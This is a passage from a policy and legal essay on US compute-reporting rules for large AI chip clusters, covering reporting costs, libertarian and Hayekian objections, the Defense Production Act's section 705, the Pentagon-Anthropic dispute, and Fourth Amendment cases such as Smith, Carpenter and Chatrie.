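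| Years after the rule begins | Threshold in H100-equivalents | Price of a cluster at the threshold | Yearly reporting cost as a share of that price (BIS's hours) | The same, with ten times the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $4 billion | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 12,500 | $245 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1,560 | $15 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| 6 | 195 | $920,000 | 7% | 72% |

For the first two years the burden is trivial on any assumption. By the sixth year the rule would cover university laboratories and small companies, and if the industry is right about how many hours reporting takes, the annual cost of reporting on a cluster would be nearly as high as its purchase price. The capture argument would then be a good one. Tying the threshold to the largest known clusters would avoid the problem.

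Replacing compute with some other measure could bring small developers back under the reporting requirement. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) agreed that the government would benefit from the data but called computing power a poor measure of risk, and recommended thresholds based on what a model can do. Such thresholds would probably identify dangerous models better, but they would also require a report from a ten-person company with an unusually efficient model, which a hardware threshold would exempt. The Center also worried that contributors to open-source projects may not know who "owns" a model. That difficulty comes from the questions about model weights and wouldn't arise for hardware, since a building with 100,000 chips has a clear owner.

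A licence would change the answer much more than a longer form. Suppose the $4 billion cluster has a useful life of five years. Each month that it stands idle while the owner waits for permission wastes

$4 billion ÷ 60 = $67 million,

a thousand times BIS's figure for a whole year of reports. A company that knows the licensing officials may wait less, and its competitors may lobby to make others wait longer. Newcomers who couldn't get a licence would have to rent from companies that could, which is the dependence that Swanson predicts in Infonomena.

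Some supporters of the BIS draft did want to move in this direction. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) called for a registry of individual chips in large clusters and customer checks on domestic buyers. Chaudhry also suggested that mechanisms built into chips could later support licensing, with permissions that officials could revoke or let expire.

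### What officials cannot know in advance

Free-market economists also object to central direction on grounds they usually trace to Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about the best uses of a resource is scattered among millions of people, and much of it does not exist until somebody tries something. A regulator therefore can't know in advance which uses of computing power will matter.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine criticisms of Plan A in 2026, which the AI Futures Project quotes at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier compared the plan to the worst kinds of central planning, with an elite deciding which research is permissible and capping the world's compute. He thought societies should continue by trial and error, except for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, where precaution made sense. He argued that people learn about a technology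 by developing it, and that if the world had paused at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it would understand AI far less well today. He also found it unimaginative to picture a superintelligence that cures cancer while governments still rely on top-down control.

The AI Futures Project replied that Krier had the plan backwards. Private companies would still work out how to make AI safe, while regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research. The delay would give everyone ten more years to experiment before superintelligence, and outsiders could learn from the experiments because companies would have to publish their research. The plan would also let developers continue to roughly the most capable systems they can still control, rather than pausing them at a primitive stage like GPT-2. In the discussion that followed, a member of the project conceded that Plan A would involve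 governments in AI more than they are now, but said it relies on several cap-and-trade schemes, which he considered the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate.

Cap and trade answers part of the objection. If companies can buy and sell permits, the market decides whether drug design or video recommendation gets the chips, and no official has to rank them. But an official still has to set the total, which requires weighing all the uses that a lower cap would prevent, including those nobody has thought of yet. The reply also conflates two kinds of experiment. Plan A allows more time for research on safety and regulation, but fewer attempts by businesses to find out what more capable AI is good for. Several readers were unimpressed by the reply for another reason. One said that it blurred the line between misrepresentation and "vehement disagreement", and that a reasonable person could think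 compulsory transparency was too large a change to make at once.

Krier's position has a gap, because trial and error works only when people survive the errors. He accepts this limit for biosecurity. His main disagreement with the AI Futures Project is over whether superintelligence is also one of the few cases where trial and error is too dangerous, and the economics of knowledge can't settle that.

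Very little of this applies to a notice rule. Officials who only receive a report aren't allocating chips, and they may know slightly more than before. The knowledge problem returns when they act on the reports, for instance to decide whether to support "the development of specific types of models", a use that BIS had in mind in the Federal Register (2024). A Hayekian would say that BIS cannot know which types deserve support, even with a list of clusters and their speeds.

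### A list worth stealing

SIIA objected to the draft's reliance on email. It pointed to recent breaches of government data and warned about the common practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, which does not protect the file once an intruder can read the inbox. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. SIIA recommended a secure online portal and an isolated storage system, and CCIA and the Chamber asked that the reports be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests.

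How much a thief would gain depends on what the file contains. A list of owners, locations and speeds would mostly repeat what Epoch AI publishes, although plans for the next six months would be new and valuable to a competitor. MIRI wanted BIS to ask for a good deal more, including:

- which employees can physically reach the hardware
- how the owner detects intruders
- where someone can shut the cluster down, and who has the authority to order it
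- which employees with access to sensitive information have recently left.

A regulator has sensible reasons to want each of these, since one who worries about stolen models should care about a data centre's locks. But the answers would also be extremely useful to a spy or saboteur, who could get them for every large American site by breaking into one agency instead of fifteen companies. MIRI noted that leaks would be "a large security liability to the data centers" and proposed three tiers of secrecy, with the strictest protection for technical secrets and security measures. It would be safer if the agency did not hold the most dangerous details at all. Inspectors could read a company's security plan on its premises and record only whether it was adequate.

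The security objection is weak if the government requires only a short notice, but strong if it requires a long questionnaire. It also limits what supporters can reasonably ask for, because the details about a site that are most useful to officials are often also the most useful to an attacker.

### Moving abroad

A company is unlikely to build a multibillion-dollar data centre abroad to avoid paperwork costing $67,000, or even $670,000, a year, although critics of technology regulation often predict that companies will leave. Electricity prices and the speed of a grid connection would matter far more, and sending the chips to some countries would require an export licence. BIS's draft also covered the foreign branches of American companies, so it would have applied to a data centre that a company built itself in Norway. It did not clearly cover a subsidiary incorporated there, which is a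 separate legal entity.

The prediction is more plausible for rules stronger than a notice requirement. SIIA and four other technology associations warned the Biden administration in a letter that proposed controls on chip exports could drive America's partners towards other suppliers. A foreign buyer who can't get an Nvidia chip, or who faces a long wait for one, has good reason to look elsewhere. An American buyer who can get the chip immediately and only has to file a form later has little reason to do so. Swanson argues that foreign governments are unlikely to comply with American restrictions on AI, so the restrictions would mainly hold back Americans. That is true of a cap on training, but a company loses no computing power by reporting how much it has.

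### The state, the companies and the Anthropic case

These arguments reflect a disagreement about whether governments or private firms are more dangerous. Crews writes that "the threat is less that private firms will misbehave than that government will". Krier similarly thinks that the state has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has, and that transferring power from AI companies to governments would not solve the problem of concentrated power. On this view, even under a modest notice rule, officials would learn where a company's most valuable equipment is and have another opportunity to make trouble for companies they dislike.

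The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the obvious test case. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

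The courts have disagreed on whether this was punishment. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. The same judge blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

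The case shows that an American government is willing to use its full power against an AI company over the company's own safety policies, and that at least one judge thought this broke the law. Anyone designing a compute law should assume that some future official will have a grudge. But the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions because it was negotiating a contract with the company, and it acted through its power as a customer. It didn't need to know how many chips anyone owned, so the case does not show that a hardware report would have made things worse.

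Information about compute might have mattered for the order to contractors. Amazon, which runs Anthropic's largest site, also sells cloud services to the military, so the order could have threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power as well as its sales. Amazon's role was already public, but for a less famous developer, a government would first have to find out who rented it the machines. It could learn this from a customer check that required cloud providers to report their clients, but not from a notice of who owns a cluster.

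BIS's questionnaire would have been more useful to a hostile official than a list, because BIS could have asked about almost anything related to national security and rejected answers as incomplete as often as it liked. An official could have overwhelmed one company with questions while accepting a single page from its rival, and it would have looked like ordinary administration.

The AI Futures Project replied to Krier that the government already has enormous power over AI companies. The president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or cut off its revenue with export controls, so the project asked how Plan A would add to that power. One reader objected that such steps do serious political damage to a president and may fail in court. The Anthropic rulings support this objection, since the administration lost one case and won the other narrowly. A power that officials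 can use quietly, through routine paperwork, is more useful to them than one they must defend before a judge.

Supporters of transparency fear the companies instead. Alexander expects that, by default, one company will win the race to build superintelligence, perhaps as completely as Google won internet search, and then share control with its government or fight over it. If the company has developed its systems in secret, legislatures and the public will find out too late to act. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing development and spreading the technology. Its forecast for 2035 is that about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it. *AI 2040 Mistakes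 Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that the plan ignores the possibility that AI will strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China.

This argument supports a different rule from the one BIS proposed. Under the draft, companies would have reported in confidence to the executive branch, so the public and rival developers would have learned nothing, and Congress would have had no automatic access. Someone who fears concentrated power in both companies and government should want the government to publish the basic facts about each cluster. MIRI's lowest tier of secrecy, for information that is nearly harmless if disclosed, would allow this.

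Legislation can also restrain the state directly. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) supports a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026. The bill would require a warrant to compel disclosure of Americans' chatbot logs and would stop federal agencies from buying personal data without one. The Foundation argues that AI makes bulk records far more dangerous in a government's hands, because software can now assemble millions of scattered details into an account of one person's life. A register of a few dozen clusters isn't a bulk record of that kind, so someone could consistently support both the bill and a notice rule.

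Evidence could help decide between the two fears, and some may already exist. An inspector general could find out who in government has read the answers to BIS's 2024 survey. The inspector general could also check whether companies that later quarrelled with an administration faced more follow-up questions, leaks or lost contracts than companies of similar size that did not. If officials' treatment of companies depended more on politics than on the size of their projects, the critics would have a strong case.

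The supporters' claim that secrecy about hardware gives companies power needs a different test. Under a notice rule, auditors could compare companies' reports with Epoch AI's earlier independent estimates. If the reports revealed large clusters that outsiders had missed, and Congress or the public then used that knowledge to check a company, the secrecy would have been giving companies real power. If the reports matched the estimates, any advantage companies gain from secrecy must come from something a list of chips would not reveal, such as what their unreleased models can do.

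## Whether a president can impose notice without Congress

Congress never voted on the reporting duties in Biden's order. He imposed them under a Korean War-era statute, and many of the order's critics thought the statute did not give him that power. Their objection is about who may make such a rule, so it applies even if the form is short.

### The Defense Production Act and section 705

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that the government could get what it needed from industry during the Korean War. Three of its titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including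 a power to demand information.

The president may use the act only for "national defense", but Congress has repeatedly widened the meaning of that phrase. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) notes that the phrase covered military and atomic energy operations in 1950 and now also covers energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

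Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", if it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for the act's "enforcement or administration". This expressly includes information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where BIS uses it mainly to survey particular industries.

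A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for wilfully refusing to answer. A year of reporting to BIS might cost about $67,000, so a company willing to accept a criminal conviction might save money by refusing.

Biden's order cited the act without naming a section. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), infers that he relied on section 705, because the order's wording follows it closely. The order's rules on foreign cloud customers were based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Mondaq, 2023). A president can use that law only after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, so it could hardly support a general duty on American buyers to give notice.

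### The argument that Biden exceeded the act

Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, put the legal objection to a House subcommittee that March. Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. His main argument runs:

1. A president can make companies report only if Congress has authorised it.
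2. Section 705 authorises it only to carry out the Defense Production Act.
3. The purpose of that act is to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs.
4. The order's reporting duties had other purposes.
5. Congress had therefore not authorised them.

Hardly anyone disputes that a president's order needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. People disagree about the act's purpose and whether the order fits it.

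Chilson notes that governments typically use the act to have their own orders filled first, and sometimes to pay for more capacity. Surveys under section 705 mostly help officials decide where to spend that money. Biden's order instead demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract, and it did nothing to increase production. There was also no shortage to correct, since the order itself described AI as advancing rapidly.

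Chilson also thought a president could not use a general reference to an old statute to pre-empt Congress, which was considering 78 bills on AI at the time. He regarded the act as an emergency power, but the order identified no emergency and imposed "ongoing" duties with no end date. He predicted that the order would mainly produce "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy without Congress.

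The attorneys general of Utah and nineteen other states had written to the Commerce Department the month before. In their letter, as Chilson quotes it, they complained that companies would have to report their "ongoing or planned activities", conduct tests based on federal regulations and give the government the results. Only the complaint about reporting activities would apply to a simple hardware notice, which involves no tests.

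Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad, but says that the words "enforcement or administration" limit the president's discretion to the act's purposes. She adds that past presidents mostly used the act to obtain tangible things, such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. She thinks both Trump and Biden went too far, Trump by using it in 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden by using it in 2022 to speed up production of baby formula. In her view the AI order was a further departure, because it addressed vague worries about bias, transparency and ethics in a fast-growing industry.

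Mehra also thinks courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted it. She cites *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about how far a federal agency could change the way the country generates electricity. Biden's order as a whole might have raised a question of that size. A duty to report hardware is much less likely to, since BIS's estimate of the hours required, at $200 an hour, comes to $1 million a year for the entire industry.

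### The argument that section 705 was enough

Bullock and colleagues consider the main public objections "legally dubious" and point out that section 705 does not require a national emergency. Mehra's quotations from the act support this reading, since one of the act's aims is to meet defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Chilson's argument about emergencies is therefore weak. His argument about bypassing Congress also fails if section 705 covers the reports, because Congress would already have granted the power, and its failure to pass other bills would not revoke it.

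Bullock and colleagues also reject a sharp distinction between production and safety. Testing is part of making any sophisticated product, and BIS has used section 705 to ask about security before. Its 2018 assessment of the companies that supply parts for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, included more than ten pages on what they paid for physical and computer security. The government had put AI on its list of technologies important to national security by 2022, and the Pentagon now buys AI models from the companies that would have had to report. These facts weaken the possible objection that a commercial chatbot, unlike a military aircraft, has no obvious connection to defence.

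The critics' argument is weaker when they infer the purpose of the reporting duties from the order's opening sections. Those sections introduced an order of almost 20,000 words that also covered employment, health care and consumer protection. The reporting duties applied only to very large clusters and potentially dangerous models.

The order's greatest legal weakness was probably its demand for "ongoing" reports. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one time, whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely. BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994. Bullock and colleagues also quote President George H. W. Bush, who said when he signed the act's renewal in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans in business. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it shows that concern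 about section 705 long predates concern about AI.

This debate has mostly been about the questions for model developers. A hardware report is easier to defend because a list of large clusters measures industrial capacity, which section 705 expressly allows the president to study. BIS's wish to know whether the government should stimulate AI development is the reason that fits the statute best, though it is also the one a natural-rights libertarian can dismiss most easily.

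A president could therefore probably send the owners of large clusters a compulsory survey, as BIS did with model developers in January 2024, and repeat it when the answers were out of date. A permanent duty to report every quarter would be harder to defend in court. The number of respondents would not be unusually large. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence, more than thirty times the number of companies BIS expected its compute rule to cover.

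Mehra herself would let a president demand some information from AI companies. She thinks courts would probably defer to an order that made companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, as long as it addressed specific threats and tangible defence needs. She would still oppose compute thresholds, which she believes slow American developers down. But if she is right about the courts, a president could revive some of Biden's questions by giving a better reason for them.

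No court had ruled on the reporting duties when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Bullock and colleagues, nobody had sued by July 2024. A later president could make the same claim about section 705.

### What else the act allows

Chilson's warning about precedent became more relevant in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened on 24 February to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded that he probably meant the power to compel contracts under Title I, and that using it would be "an enormous escalation" from collecting information. Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act didn't cover AI, though it did not make every demand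 lawful. Hegseth used other laws against the company the following month.

Title I could in theory also support a licensing system. Bullock and colleagues describe how the government might allocate scarce chips only to companies that met BIS requirements. They call this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely, and note that no president has used the power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. Still, people who fear that notice will lead to licensing have more reason to worry if the same statute could authorise both. A law that authorised only hardware reports would be safer.

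Some free-market groups object to the act itself. Grabow (2026) argues in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act* that the act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" for both parties. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law".

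### Why a statute would answer this objection but not the libertarian one

If Congress required buyers to report large clusters, the dispute over section 705 would no longer matter. Buyers could still claim that the new law violated their constitutional rights, but they couldn't say that the president had acted without Congress.

A natural-rights libertarian would object just as much if Congress approved the notice requirement, because on Nozick's view a vote can't give a group a right that none of its members had. Someone who thinks the requirement is an excellent policy could still believe that only Congress should impose it.

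Libertarians have practical reasons to care how the government makes the rule. A president can issue an order without Congress, but the next president can revoke it on his first day, as Trump did. A statute is harder to pass and to repeal, but Congress could include an indexed threshold and a deletion schedule that BIS could not waive.

### What Congress has done since

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the annual defence act in December moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law extended the act again in September 2026, but GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New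 Defense Production Starts* reports that this law runs only until 11 December. Section 705 is among the sections that expire, so a notice rule based on it would have lost its authority during the 2025 lapse and could lose it again if Congress misses another deadline.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 and narrow section 705. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so the president could demand only information that was "necessary". Information for industry studies would have to be "essential" to them. The bill would also forbid using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information. It would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, so refusing to report would cost more than a year of BIS's paperwork.

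The new wording would help a company challenge a notice rule. The company could ask why compulsory reports were essential when Epoch AI already publishes the location and estimated power of most of the largest sites. But the bill would not support Chilson's claim about emergencies, because it would require a declared emergency or disaster before a president could use the priority powers in Title I but adds no such condition to section 705.

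The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. A shorter proposal from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have extended the act to 2031 and left section 705 unchanged.

Neither proposal mentions compute reporting, but some senators have suggested laws that would require it. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework under which companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers and report large acquisitions to a federal oversight body. Romney and his colleagues introduced a related bill that December, which expired when the Congress ended about two weeks later. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Energy Department for evaluation,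 but a company that only bought chips would have nothing to submit.

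## What the Fourth and First Amendments allow

A compute law that Congress passed would still have to comply with the Bill of Rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". The First protects freedom of speech, which includes a freedom not to speak. Courts haven't yet applied either to a compute reporting rule, so the best guide is what they have decided about phones, banks and hotels. (State constitutions may give buyers further rights.)

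The Fourth Amendment objection depends on who files the report. If a cloud provider reports a customer, the customer may object that the government got his private information from the provider without his knowledge. A company that reports its own cluster can't make that objection, but it can object that the government is forcing it to hand over the information itself.

### Phone numbers and phone locations

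Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mostly defined a search as an intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. But under the third-party doctrine, a person generally has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to a business.

The standard example is *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Police suspected Michael Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. Without a warrant, they had the phone company record the numbers he dialled from home, but not the conversations. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given the company the numbers by dialling them.

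Three years earlier, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court had treated a depositor's cheques and deposit slips the same way. According to Tax Notes' summary of the case, it made no difference that federal law required the bank to keep these records. By the same reasoning, a law requiring cloud providers to keep billing records would give their customers no new protection.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they revealed far more about a person than a list of dialled numbers. It also found that Carpenter had not really chosen to share them, because a phone creates them automatically and people can hardly live a normal life without a phone.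 The Court left *Smith* and *Miller* in place, so lower courts had to work out which other digital records resembled Carpenter's.

### Chatrie v. United States

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Police learned little from witnesses and cameras, except that he seemed to be talking on a mobile phone. Police then obtained a "geofence" warrant, as Justice Elena Kagan recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). It ordered Google to find every phone in its records that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google could do this because hundreds of millions of people had turned on its Location History feature, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

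Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 people for the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them and received data on two hours of their movements, then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On 29 June 2026 the Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Kagan wrote for five justices, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan argued that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. It recorded a person's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in Carpenter's case, and could indicate which floor of a building someone was on. People also used it as a kind of diary. Kagan compared it to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even if they are stored on Google's servers.

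The government replied that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan answered that two hours could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information officials obtain. The government also argued that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily because he had to switch the feature on. But Google had repeatedly prompted users to do so, and had warned Android users that their phones might not work correctly without it. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves switching something on, so the government's argument would have left very little protected.

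The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled at least the last two steps unlawful, because the police, not a judge, had decided whose data to open. The ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one.

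Gorsuch would drop the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test and the third-party doctrine, and ask instead whether the government searched someone's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location data, and his agreement with Google called it "your" information, so Gorsuch considered it his even though Google stored it. Libertarians who start from property rights will like this approach. The Cato Institute filed a brief in the case, and Gorsuch cited it for the claim that more than half the states treat digital records as personal property.

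Justice Samuel Alito dissented, and Justices Thomas and Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He thought the Court should not have taken the case, because its ruling would not change the outcome and Google had since moved the data onto users' own phones, where a warrant like this one can't reach it. On the merits, he saw no difference between Chatrie and the depositor in *Miller*, because both had given information to a company that used it for its own business and had taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Bank records also reveal which causes people give money to and which doctors they see, and Alito could not see why police could get these without a warrant but needed one for two hours of someone's location. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for "a person's Amazon purchase history".

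### Whether the ruling protects records of compute

Anyone who rents chips from Amazon has made an Amazon purchase, so the answer to Alito's question would nearly settle the matter. Alito accepted that such records fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the majority had not openly changed this. The law firm WilmerHale, which filed a brief in the case, agrees in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law, though it thinks they cover less and less of modern life. The firm expects courts to protect a record more readily if the user treats it as his own or if it reveals his personal activities.

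A bill for computing power has a weak claim to protection on both counts. The provider writes it and needs it to get paid. It reveals how much a company spent and roughly how large a model it could have trained, which may be a valuable secret but isn't an intimate one. Quarterly reports would give the government four entries a year on each customer, while Location History recorded about 263,000. Gorsuch's property test probably wouldn't protect the bill either, because a customer can't edit or delete the provider's invoice. Renting $70 million worth of chips is also not among "the ordinary things cell-phone users do", for which Kagan refused to penalise people.

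Kagan's reasoning carries a risk for supporters of mandatory notice. If a court decided that compute records were private, supporters would gain nothing by pointing out that the report was only a page long, because in *Chatrie* the Court refused to excuse a search for being small.

The government's power to demand more detailed records is less certain. The login records in BIS's January 2024 draft, for example, would have included internet addresses. Appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an internet address. But Google used internet addresses, among other signals, to work out where phones were, so a long enough log of them might show where an engineer spent each day. After *Chatrie*, that engineer could reasonably argue that the log is a record of location.

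### Lu on what a provider may be made to search

Lu (2025) examined these questions the year before *Chatrie* in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Lu begins with what cloud companies can see. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also sell "confidential computing", which shields data from the provider even while the machine is working on it. A provider therefore knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but may be unable to find out what the customer was training.

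Lu next argues that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons doesn't violate it. If the company searches them on the government's behalf, however, it becomes a government agent and the amendment applies.

Courts have developed this rule largely in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020 an appeals court held that Google, which had scanned files voluntarily, was not a government agent. Lu concludes that a cloud provider could safely report what it already knows from running its business. A provider could hardly claim to be acting for its own purposes if a law made it inspect customers' training data, which none of the big three providers is publicly known to do.

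Lu thinks BIS's January 2024 draft did not cross this line, because it required providers to report only the training runs they knew about. That is a little generous, since the draft covered models that could help with cyberattacks, and Lu acknowledges that BIS never explained how anyone would determine what a model could do. A nervous provider might have started checking customers' training runs to be sure it had nothing to report.

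Even a provider's voluntary search can raise a Fourth Amendment question. If its software flags a training run as suspicious and officials open the customer's data without any employee having checked it, they may learn more than the provider did. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant in that situation.

Lu then asks whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they have encrypted, and compares encryption to locking a briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing a letter in a foreign language, which the police have always been free to translate. Lu sides with Kerr's critics, who reply that a clever reader can learn a language but cannot guess a modern encryption key.

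Lu thinks that under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect the amount of compute a customer bought, the usage logs or the details of the machines, because these are business records like the phone numbers in *Smith*. Encrypted content probably is protected, though the government might argue that customers gave up this protection when they accepted the provider's terms of service. Courts are divided on that argument, and Lu found nothing in the big providers' terms that clearly warned customers of monitoring for the police.

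*Chatrie* strengthens the part of this analysis that deals with content. Kagan did not say that people had to encrypt their emails and documents to expect privacy in them. A start-up's training data and model weights are fairly similar to documents on someone else's server, so Lu's comparison with a locked briefcase may no longer be necessary. The argument from terms of service is also weaker, since the Court gave so little weight to Chatrie's acceptance of Google's prompts. However, a business whose lawyers help negotiate a large cloud contract would have more trouble saying it hadn't understood the terms.

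Lu's conclusion about purchase and usage figures probably still holds, though it is less certain. The UNC School of Government thinks *Chatrie* "casts serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. But Kagan wrote about what an individual may expect to keep private, and nearly every customer large enough to trigger a report would be a company.

### When an owner reports itself

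The third-party doctrine doesn't help the government when a company has to report its own cluster, because the company hasn't shared that information with anyone. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement to report cash transactions over $10,000. The banks had argued that the requirement was an unreasonable search. The Court replied that businesses have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret", quoting a 1950 case about reports to the Federal Trade Commission.

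In the main opinion, Justice William Rehnquist emphasised that the rule covered only "abnormally large transactions" and that a bank already had most of the information. Any further questions it had to ask the customer were limited and relevant. The Supreme Court applied a three-part test from the 1950 case. The agency must have authority to ask, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the agency's purpose.

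Under a properly authorised law, requiring a report on a cluster's owner, location and speed should easily satisfy the Fourth Amendment, because the purchase is abnormally large and the owner knows the answers. BIS's September 2024 questionnaire is harder to defend because its list of topics was expressly open-ended, which a company could call indefinite. A corporation couldn't refuse to answer by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination, since the Court held in *Shultz* that the banks, as corporations, had no such privilege.

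The decision is narrower than its reputation, though. The Court held that the bank customers who had also sued had no standing to challenge the domestic reports, because none claimed to have made a cash transaction over $10,000. It did uphold requirements that individuals report their foreign bank accounts and report carrying more than $5,000 into or out of the country. Those requirements are closer to a compute notice than the banks' reports are, because people had to report on themselves. But the Court relied partly on Congress's broad power over foreign commerce, which would not help justify requiring notice of chips bought for a site in Texas.

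Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but warned that any significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because people's spending can reveal their associations and beliefs. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed, and without those two the majority would have had only four votes.

Justice William Douglas remarked in dissent that the government would also find reports from every bookshop, drugstore and hardware store useful. A compute notice is more or less the hardware store report, although notice of a $3 billion purchase reveals very little about the buyer's private life.

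### When officials want to check

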